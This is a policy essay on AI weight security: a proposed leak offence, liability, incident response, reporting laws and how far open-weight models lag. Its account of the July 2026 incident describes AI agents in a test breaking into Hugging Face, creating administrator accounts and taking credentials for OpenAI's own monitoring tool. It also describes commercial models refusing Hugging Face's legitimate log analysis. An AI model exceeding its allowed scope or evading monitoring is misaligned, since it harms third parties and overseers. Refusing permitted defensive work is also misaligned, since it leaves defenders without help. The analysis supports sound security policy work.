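The central act would be giving protected weights to someone with no right to them. Posting a file, handing over a drive and lending an outsider a login to the storage system should all count, because each can let an unauthorized person obtain the weights.

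Copying weights to an unapproved place is harder to judge. The police would like to arrest a thief at this stage, before anybody else has the file. But researchers sometimes break security rules to finish an experiment, and one who moves weights to the wrong server is less culpable than one who posts them. The law could treat knowing removal as a lesser offence and reserve the heaviest penalties for disclosure. It could also punish attempts and conspiracies, so that an employee who has agreed a price and copied the file would be liable even if the buyer had not yet received it.

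The law would make more sense if it based guilt on the danger that the designation has already established and let actual harm increase the sentence. Requiring proof that the leak caused harm would make the law nearly useless, because investigators might have to wait years for an attack and then show that the attacker had used the leaked model and not a similar one.

The law would also have to specify whose permission counts. If any executive could authorise a transfer, a corrupt one could approve their own leak. Requiring written approval from two named officers would follow the two-person rule that RAND recommends for exporting weights.

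### What the leaker has to know

A serious crime generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, as Just Security explains. Many American laws distinguish four such states of mind, roughly following the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute completed in 1962.

| Mental element | What the prosecutor would prove | Consequence for a law on leaks |
|---|---|---|
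| Intent | The accused wanted a particular result, such as harm to the public | Misses most sellers and protesters, who want money or openness |
| Knowledge | The accused was aware that the weights were protected and the transfer unauthorised | Covers sellers and protesters but excuses honest mistakes |
| Recklessness | The accused saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a leak and ignored it | Adds people who switch off a safeguard for convenience |
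| Negligence | The accused failed to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Adds accidents |

Knowledge is the mental state that best fits this offence. An employee who sends weights to a contractor, believing that a manager has approved it, would commit no crime. One who suspects that nobody approved the transfer and takes care not to ask might still be guilty, since American courts often treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. The offence should not require the accused to have known exactly what the model could do, because few employees see all the test results.

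A lower standard has precedents. The US Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for a person who, through gross negligence, lets national defence information leave its proper place. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill included a misdemeanour for recklessness, according to Mowshowitz. But government secrecy rules are older and clearer than those in AI laboratories, where staff may reasonably disagree about which shortcuts are dangerous. If a legislature wants to punish recklessness, it should limit the offence to people who knowingly bypass a specific safeguard and make the penalty much lower.

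### Six cases

The choice of mental element settles some cases, while others depend more on which acts the law covers.

| Case | If the law requires knowledge | If negligence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| An employee sells weights | Guilty | Guilty |
| An employee posts weights in protest | Guilty | Guilty |
| An engineer misconfigures storage | Not guilty | Guilty if a careful engineer would have noticed |
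| A researcher downloads a leaked copy | Guilty only if the law covers receiving weights | The same |
| A host ignores a valid notice | Guilty only if the law covers continued hosting | The same |
| A developer publishes its own weights | Not guilty | Not guilty |

**The seller** is the easiest to convict, and the new offence would add least in this case because theft law already applies. It would mainly change the sentence, which could reflect the model's danger as well as the developer's loss.

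**The protester** who leaks weights out of a sincere belief in open science is the main reason to have the offence. That belief should not be a defence, because the public did not agree to take the risk. A judge could still consider it when passing sentence, but should not be lenient with every idealist, because posting a model publicly spreads it furthest.

**The engineer who misconfigures storage** should not face prison. A mistake like the one that made Anthropic's internal files public in 2026 could one day involve weights. The person who made the mistake will often be the first to notice it, and the threat of prosecution would give them a reason to stay quiet. American aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An engineer who reports an exposed folder within minutes should have at least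 as much protection. The employer is a better target because it chose the system and decided how much to spend on checking it.

**The researcher** might want a leaked copy to measure how dangerous the model is or how easily its safeguards can be removed. That work is useful, and the leak has already happened. But torrent software normally uploads pieces of a file to other people while downloading it, so the researcher could be spreading the model without thinking of it as publication. The law could punish knowing redistribution but not simple possession. For the most dangerous models, it could require researchers to register and get their copy from an official source, which would at least stop them from helping to distribute the leak.

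A host becomes a suspect once it knows what it is storing. A good notice can establish that knowledge if the host reads it. General laws on helping criminals may not cover a host that merely fails to act. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the group's material. The law would therefore need an express duty to act. A fine seems right for a host that is slow or disorganised, and prosecution for one that confirmed that the file matched the leaked weights and kept it online. The American law that shields hosts from many civil claims over users' content would not prevent a federal prosecution.

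**The developer that publishes its own model** has not leaked anything, because it owns the weights and has authorised the release. Whether it should be free to do so is a separate question. In 2024, the *Recommendations* of NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favoured monitoring open models and keeping the option to restrict future ones. The American *2025 AI Action Plan* says that the decision is "fundamentally up to the developer". NTIA's *Policy Approaches* records the opposing view that limits on release could make biological weapons harder to acquire. If a legislature wanted to ban release, it should do so in a separate rule, because including the ban in a law about betrayal would treat Meta's release policy as the same kind of act as theft.

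### Free speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech, so a law against posting weights would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are less obviously expressive, since nobody writes them by hand and hardly anybody can read them. However, researchers publish them partly so that others can study them.

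Protection for code is also limited. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Another federal appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding the magazine to post it or link to it, because the law targeted the program's function rather than any message. The same reasoning would probably support a narrow law on dangerous weights, though no court appears to have decided the question.

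People who report on a leak have a much stronger claim. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call. The host had taken no part in the recording, and the call concerned a matter of public interest. A newspaper should therefore be free to report that a model has leaked, describe what it can do and publish a developer's internal emails about it, since none of this gives readers the weights. Linking to the weights is harder to protect, and *Corley* suggests that a law could forbid it where the person knows what the link leads to and wants to spread it.

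Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* discusses *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had based his article on public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. An employee who copies confidential weights has a weaker free-speech claim than Morland, who broke no promise to an employer. The case is more relevant to court orders against publication, which achieve little once the same information is available elsewhere.

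*Progressive* was about prior restraint, an order that prevents publication in advance, which American courts regard with particular suspicion. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute made a similar objection to the permits in the Center for AI Policy's bill, calling it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz, who reports the remark, thought Cato made this kind of complaint too readily. Punishing a leaker afterwards is not a prior restraint, so a narrow offence would avoid the strongest form of this objection.

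### Whistleblowers and legitimate research

Employees of AI companies may know about dangers their employers are hiding. A new felony could frighten them into silence even if it did not apply to them, since few people will risk prison on their own reading of a statute. But almost no whistleblower needs to disclose weights. Test results, emails and safety reports are usually better evidence, and they don't give anybody a working model. A law that protected only the weights would not change the rules for disclosing these documents.

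There are exceptions, such as when an employee believes that a model contains a hidden instruction to favour its maker, and an independent expert might need the model itself to check. The law should allow a confidential disclosure to a secure public body that can run the tests. American trade-secret law already gives immunity to people who confidentially tell an official or a lawyer about a suspected crime, but that would not help much if the danger were legal. A report to the government would also not be enough if officials were the ones misusing the model. An inspector general or a congressional committee with secure facilities could receive such reports. In 2024 Gladstone AI asked Congress to explore whistleblower protections alongside licensing and liability, and the Center for AI Policy's bill also contained such protections. Without them, the offence would give companies a powerful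 way to intimidate their staff.

Broad definitions, such as those in H.R. 8283, can also discourage research. The bill's definition of a "model extraction attack" can include breaking a developer's terms of service, if those terms forbid using a model's answers to train another model. Any foreign person who carries out such an attack is an "entity of concern" under the bill, which could include a Canadian academic who trained a small model on Claude's answers to study distillation. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants targeted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. An offence limited to copies of designated weights would affect far fewer researchers, and a private company could not widen it by rewriting its terms.

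### Deterrence

A long prison sentence will not deter an intelligence officer working from Beijing or Moscow, who may never enter a country that would make an arrest. Officers who do travel are occasionally caught. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a visiting Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology, and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Such arrests are rare, and a government that wants the technology can send someone else.

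The threat of prosecution matters more to the insider whom a foreign agency needs. An engineer at a frontier laboratory has a high salary, a career and usually a family nearby, and may refuse a bribe for fear of losing them. But that engineer already risks prison under existing law, so the new offence would add a deterrent only for those who know that law well enough to see its gap. It might do more to deter protesters, who could otherwise tell themselves that leaking weights was not really theft.

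Developers would probably deter more employees from leaking weights by checking access records daily than legislatures would by raising the maximum sentence from ten years to 20. Daily checks would give developers a better chance of catching leakers. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does.

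Criminal law is also slow, and punishment cannot bring the weights back. These are good reasons not to rely on it for prevention, though they also apply to laws against arson or releasing a virus. The offence could still help stop a leak if it let police arrest someone who had copied the weights but not yet passed them on. Courts could also give a lower sentence to a leaker who promptly told investigators who had the weights, which would encourage leakers to help while it might still be possible to find every copy.

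A shared offence would also make extradition easier. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and Britain has no general crime of stealing trade secrets. If a protester in London posted an American company's weights, prosecutors might first have to argue about which British offence covered the leak.

### Making the developer pay

The leaker may be a badly supervised employee with little money. The company decides how many people can access the weights and how closely to supervise them, so some proposals would make it pay for the harm. According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone's plan included a civil duty of care that covered safeguarding model weights. He read the proposal as partly imposing strict liability, which means a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill also included strict liability, along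 with joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible.

Even without a new law, a victim could sue for negligence or argue that keeping dangerous weights is an abnormally dangerous activity. The law professor Gabriel Weil discusses these options in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. One advantage of liability is that a company's potential bill rises with the risks it takes, so a regulator does not have to specify every precaution. Suppose better security would cost $50 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a leak by one percentage point. If a leak would cause $10 billion of harm, the security would prevent an expected $100 million of harm a year, twice its cost. A company that had to pay for the harm would therefore have good reason to buy the security.

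The incentive weakens if the company cannot pay. A start-up with $2 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so the same security would save it only $20 million a year in expected payments, and taking the risk would be cheaper. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer inspected the company's security and charged more when it was poor. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argue that insurance should complement clear liability, not replace it.

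Causation is a bigger problem. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used the leaked model, but the developer has no record of what the model does on somebody else's machine. The company would also argue that the attacker's crime, not its own poor security, caused the loss. Even under strict liability, where the victim need not prove carelessness, they would still have to connect the model to the harm. Civil claims may therefore work better for leaks whose harm is easy to trace than for those whose damage is spread across thousands of attacks by strangers.

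Prosecuting the company would be difficult under the usual American rule, which holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, because a leaker normally acts against the company's interests. In Britain, a company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures. An equivalent offence for leaks would encourage good security, but it would also punish the victim of a theft. Britain's newer offence of failing to prevent fraud specifically avoids punishing victims.

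One advantage of fines for poor security is that a regulator can impose them before anything leaks, but they have to be large enough to matter. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Criminal charges would be appropriate for executives who knowingly lied to inspectors about how they protected the weights, since fines and inspections depend on truthful answers.

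## Responding in the first days after a leak

A developer that discovers a leak cannot get the weights back, but it may be able to stop a second copy from leaving, slow the spread of the first, and give the people in danger time to prepare. No published plan appears to cover a weight leak from start to finish, though most of the steps are ordinary computer security practice.

| Step | Who acts | What they need beforehand | What may go wrong |
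|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the copying | The developer's security staff, or an outsider who sees the file online | Logs of access and outgoing data, and someone on call who may stop a system | Staff dismiss the alert |
| Identify the model and its safeguards | Security and research staff | A register of copies, with test results for each version | The logs do not show which file left |
| Close the route | The developer and its cloud provider | Authority to disconnect staff and customers | A second route stays open |
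| Preserve evidence | The developer, the provider and outside investigators | Storage and communications separate from the affected network | Repairs erase the records |
| Notify authorities and hosts | The developer's lawyers and security staff | Named contacts and draft notices | The recipient does not see the danger |
| Seek removal | Hosts, police and courts | Codes that identify the file | Torrents and private copies survive |
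| Warn those at risk | The developer and government agencies | A list of exposed organisations | The warning arrives after the attack |

The steps overlap in practice. A developer should call the police while its engineers are still closing the route, and it can warn software companies before it knows who has the file.

### How long it took in July 2026

The best recent evidence on response times is the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test of their hacking ability. The two companies had to notice an intruder, work out who was behind it and stop it, as they would after a leak. The agents did not steal frontier weights, however. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with such hacking tests.

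On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then disclosed it on 16 July, still not knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

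On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, which at first seemed unrelated. While investigating it the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

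OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, therefore took a week after it ended to find out. The company initially said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack by then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

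A connection of one gigabit per second could send a one-terabyte model about 75 times in a week. OpenAI's agents ran on its own machines and left written records of their reasoning, which are advantages that the victim of a theft would lack. But a developer may watch the servers that hold its best weights more closely than OpenAI watched this test. The July dates are a good reason not to assume that a developer would know of a leak within hours, though they can't be used to predict how long it would go unnoticed.

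### Finding out what has gone

The decision of 27 June illustrates a common difficulty. Software can raise an alarm, but a person then has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to interrupt valuable work. A developer could settle this in advance by ordering staff to stop any unexplained transfer from the servers that hold weights and investigate afterwards. Some of these interruptions would be mistakes, but losing an afternoon's work, as a team might, is less serious than a permanent leak. Alerts also need a quick response outside working hours. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

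If the weights have appeared online, the developer can download the file and compare it with its register of copies. Otherwise, staff have only the logs, which may show that a terabyte of data left the developer's systems but not what the data contained.

Staff need to establish exactly which version of the model the thief took, because the safeguards may differ. If the developer saved a checkpoint before training the model to refuse requests, the thief has no refusal training to remove. Internal copies may also run without the filters that customers get. One of the models in the July attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but the agents ran it "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards". Staff should also check whether the thief took encryption keys, the code that runs the model or the scaffolding.

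All of this depends on an accurate register. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal model family mainly responsible for the attack. It then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Nobody is known to have stolen that checkpoint, but after a real leak, the thief might still be able to reach a copy that staff had overlooked.

### Why earlier capability tests save time

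The developer's next steps depend on what the model can do. Automated tests of its hacking ability can finish in hours or days, but a study of whether it helps novices with laboratory work needs volunteers, specialists and often several weeks. A developer that did this work before the leak can use the results immediately, rather than recruiting volunteers while strangers download the model.

The test results have to apply to the leaked version with its safeguards removed. The public product's refusal to discuss viruses is little evidence of what a copy retrained to answer could do. If earlier tests showed that the unprotected model could find serious flaws in hospital software but could provide no more information about pathogens than a good textbook, the developer could call the software's makers first and avoid alarming the health authorities unnecessarily. Without those results, it would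 have to warn both, and neither would know how seriously to take the warning.

Tests before release may significantly underestimate what a model can do, because people later get more out of it with better tools, prompts and combinations with other systems (Tech Policy Press, 2024). The developer should therefore treat reassuring results with caution and keep testing its own copy after the leak, using whatever techniques are published by people who obtained the weights.

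### Closing the route and keeping the evidence

The developer and its cloud provider cancel logins, replace keys and disconnect machines to close the route used for the leak. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents had created. Someone needs the authority to take such steps at any hour, even if they interrupt service to paying customers. If approval takes four hours, the whole weights file may be copied out before anyone acts.

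Repairs can destroy evidence, since rebuilding a computer erases the records on it. Before removing files from an outside account the agents had used, OpenAI preserved copies, which provided the match with Hugging Face's stolen credentials. Without them, the two companies might have taken longer to realise they were investigating the same attack. After a leak, similar records could show where the weights went, and prosecutors would need them later.

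Investigators also need a communication channel that the intruder cannot read. Axios reported that the agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A human intruder with the same access might have been able to follow the investigation. Separate phones and accounts, set up in advance, would be a cheap precaution.

Hugging Face instead struggled to read the evidence quickly enough, because the attacker had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first gave them to commercial AI models, whose safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

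Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its network. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. It does not say how much time it lost to the commercial models' refusals.

The advice suits a company with chips and specialists. A regional hospital attacked by someone using a leaked model may have neither, and would probably depend on an outside security firm. AI developers could help by vetting such firms in advance and giving them accounts with looser filters. They would not have to weaken safeguards for everyone else, and Hugging Face did not ask them to.

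### Notices, removal and warnings

The developer should tell the police, the national cybersecurity agency and the other leading developers, since the same thief may be trying to get into those developers' systems. By the time Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion into its systems, it had reported it to law enforcement. The developer should also notify the sites that host the file.

Tech Policy Press describes a response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with four stages: prepare, monitor, execute and recover. It acknowledges that the framework's containment tools, such as blocking users or withdrawing the model, do little or nothing once the weights are public. Anyone who hosts the leaked file then has more power over its spread than the model's developer does.

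Takedown notices to hosts work best while the file is on only one or two sites. Meta's requests for LLaMA got many pages removed but could not stop the torrents. A developer that has its identifying codes, draft notices and contacts ready could send the first notice within minutes. But a notice confirms that the file is genuine, which may attract more downloads, so a private call to the host may be wiser while the leak is still a rumour. If a foreign intelligence service has the only stolen copy, there is no host to notify, and the response falls to diplomats and intelligence agencies.

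A warning can help even if removal fails, because the victims of an attack may not recognise the model behind it. Hugging Face, for example, did not at first recognise the model behind the attack it suffered. A useful warning would describe what the leaked model can do and what to check first, without explaining how to carry out an attack. Those who can fix the problem should receive the warning privately before the public hears the details.

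Software companies can act on such a warning within days. After a leak, they would have no head start like the one early access to Mythos provided, so the developer would have to offer them its own copy immediately. If the model helps with biological weapons, a warning could prompt companies that make DNA to check suspicious orders more carefully. Developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer, so health authorities would largely have to rely on what they had already prepared.

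A company's lawyers may want to delay any warning until the company is certain of the facts. To prevent this, the company could promise publicly, before any leak, to warn exposed organisations within a fixed time of confirming a theft, perhaps 24 hours, and to correct the warning later if necessary. A late warning would then be harder to defend than an honest mistake in a prompt one.

### What developers have to report

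California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that found its weights on a torrent site would therefore not have to report the leak under this clause until it had caused death or injury.

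Two of the law's three other triggers also require harm. One covers deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model. The other covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The third trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, other than in a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This trigger might apply if a model secretly copied itself to another company's servers, but it would not apply if an engineer sold the weights.

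The developer also has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft does not count as one until it has led to an injury. Even the leak of a model that could help someone make a pathogen would therefore not trigger the deadline until someone had been hurt, although a warning could help most in the first days. The law's separate section on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which includes thefts that result in damage to or loss of property, but that definition does not govern the duty to report.

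European and New York rules set shorter deadlines.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a theft of weights counts | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include exfiltration of weights | Apparently the same as California, after amendments |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | 5 days for such a breach | 72 hours |
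| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The European rule is the most useful of the three for a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because the Code names exfiltration of weights. But the AI Act itself only requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their consequences, such as death or serious damage to property. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that a theft with no known victims was not a serious incident.

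The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 required developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Later amendments appear to have replaced this with California's narrower definition while keeping the 72-hour deadline. If so, New York officials would hear about reportable leaks sooner than California's, but would not hear about most leaks.

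Other laws may fill part of the gap. A company listed on an American stock exchange generally must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. But investors are not the people who most need to know, and a public filing might alert a thief who believed that nobody had noticed.

California could improve its rule by dropping the injury requirement for thefts of frontier weights and asking for a short confidential report within a day or two. The state already exempts incident reports from its public-records law and may share them with the federal government. The public will see only anonymised summaries, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

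### The 2024 study of American preparedness

A report of a leak is useful only if the official who receives it knows what to do. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies, including a theft of weights. They wrote a plausible scenario for each, listed the ways officials might detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps.

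In the theft scenario, an American company has built a system that makes AI research about ten times as fast, and it plans to pause until it can control the system. Intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments know about it. One of those governments then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build even more powerful systems. It either loses control of those systems or uses them to attack other countries.

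Wasil and colleagues thought the American government would have few options after such a theft, so they concentrated on preventing it. Their suggestions included locking down the data centre, disrupting the attacker's operations in advance and moving the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. This emphasis makes sense when the thief is a state that keeps its copy secret, but it is less helpful for a public leak, after which officials could still help warn software companies, press hosts to remove the file and look for the leaker.

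The gaps they found would matter after either kind of leak. Companies did not have to tell the government about an alarming ability they discovered outside a formal safety test. A junior official who heard about a danger might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not understand why it was urgent. Few agencies had thought about how they would respond.

They made ten recommendations. To hear about threats earlier, the government should interview developers' staff regularly, run a hotline with AI specialists and place auditors inside the companies. To respond faster, it should create an AI preparedness office, build expertise, divide responsibilities clearly, write plans with contact lists and agreed triggers, and rehearse them. The other two were to protect weights before models become too dangerous and to arrange emergency communication with other countries.

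The study's method was suited to finding missing arrangements, but it could not measure how well officials would perform, because Wasil and colleagues invented the scenarios and did not test agencies on them in an exercise. They made no claim about how likely the scenarios were, and a critic could fairly object that the stolen model they imagined was far more powerful than any that existed in 2024.

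Some of the arrangements they described ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report who held their weights, how they protected them and what their safety tests had found. California now requires large developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. This gives one state earlier information about dangerous models, but its emergency office cannot do the work of a national intelligence agency.

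Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the federal government to include AI in its plans for cyber incidents. A year later, Leicht and Phillips-Robins found that most agencies still sorely lacked AI expertise, and that the deepest knowledge was in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. They warned that if civilian agencies could not handle an AI emergency, the military or intelligence services might take over by default and work largely in secret. They want the center to expand before that happens.

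The drills that Wasil and colleagues recommended would be an inexpensive way to check how much has improved. An official could phone an agency on a Friday evening to report a mock theft of weights, then time how long it takes to reach someone who can call the developer, the main hosting sites and the companies most at risk.

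## How much time controls buy, and how defenders can use it

Keeping a model's weights secret delays others' access to its capabilities. The delay lasts until someone publishes a comparable model, which may happen within months. For example, if a new closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, keeping its weights secret gives hospitals time to fix them before an equally capable open-weight model appears. If the weights leak publicly on the first day, attackers can start looking for the flaws as soon as the hospitals do.

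### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It compared the models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag.

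The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient standard, treating an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least five per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

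Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such comparisons use simple, standard set-ups without the programming tools that developers train their models to work with.

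A general score can also hide a difference in one skill. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks. On one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so a real attack could also be harder.

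These averages cannot predict when an open model will match a particular closed one. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It does not know whether open models will make similar jumps as quickly. CAISI, the American government's model-testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, which followed in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

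The estimates also apply only to people who wait for an open model. A foreign agency that secretly stole a closed model would have no lag, and defenders would not know their time had run out.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

If open models catch up quickly mainly because their developers train them on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation, stopping it would give defenders more time. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends significantly on distillation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that adversaries can match frontier abilities within months, which suggests a different explanation. If that explanation is right, ending distillation completely might lengthen open models' lag only a little.

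The length of the lag cannot show whether open models were distilled from closed ones or developed independently. A distiller normally has to wait until a closed model is on sale, so distillation would produce a lag of a few months, but independent work could produce the same lag. The open models' weaknesses may be more revealing. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. This is plausible, because closed models refuse many requests to write exploits, so a distiller would collect few examples. But a model tuned to public tests might have the same weakness without any distillation.

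Mythos Preview is a better test of whether distillation explains the short lag, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations and distillers had little chance to collect its answers. If open models match its hacking ability about as quickly as they matched earlier models, distillation is probably not the main reason. If they take much longer, Anthropic's claim will look stronger, although the size of the jump in ability could also explain the delay. Kimi K3 appeared only about three months after Mythos Preview, which is too soon for it to be strong evidence either way.

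### What a four-month delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose 1,000 organisations run vulnerable software, and every two months half of those still exposed fix it. An attacker who has to wait four months for an open-weight model would find 250 organisations still exposed, instead of the 1,000 they would have found with leaked weights on the first day.

More generally, if fixing half of the remaining systems takes *h* months and the delay lasts *t* months, the exposed share is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

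| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Immediate leak | 4-month delay | 7-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 100% | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 2 years | 100% | 89% | 82% | 71% |

The share still exposed depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. Doubling the delay to eight months, with the original two-month repair time, would leave about 6% exposed. Keeping the four-month delay and repairing twice as fast would leave the same share exposed.

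A late leak does less harm than an early one. If the weights leaked after three months, 35% of the organisations would still be exposed, and keeping them secure for a fourth month would have reduced that only to 25%. The most harmful leak is of an unreleased model. If the developer used the model internally for two months and an open equivalent appeared four months after the model's release, keeping the weights secure would have given defenders six months, enough to reduce the exposed share to 12.5%.

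The example assumes that defenders know from the first day what to fix, which requires somebody to search for the flaws with the new model or an equally good one. It also treats all organisations alike, but the last 250 would probably include hospitals that cannot easily shut down their machines and small water companies with no security staff. Those 250 could account for much more than a quarter of the possible harm.

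Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also help attackers, who can study the fix to find the original flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, which built eight complete exploits. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model produced its first demonstration in 31 minutes, and the slowest exploit took 5.7 hours. A company may need longer than that just to check that an update will not crash its systems.

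Open-weight models can already do some of this work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Keeping Mythos's weights secret does not prevent such attacks, and Firefox users would be safer only if the fixes reached them sooner. A delay helps most with flaws that attackers have not yet found by other means.

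### Indefinite control or time to adapt

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour a strategy of nonproliferation, keeping dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, describes the strategy's three parts: tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into AI systems. The reasoning is that some terrorists will try to use AI for massive attacks, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. If that is right, preparing for attacks might not be enough, because even a good defence sometimes fails.

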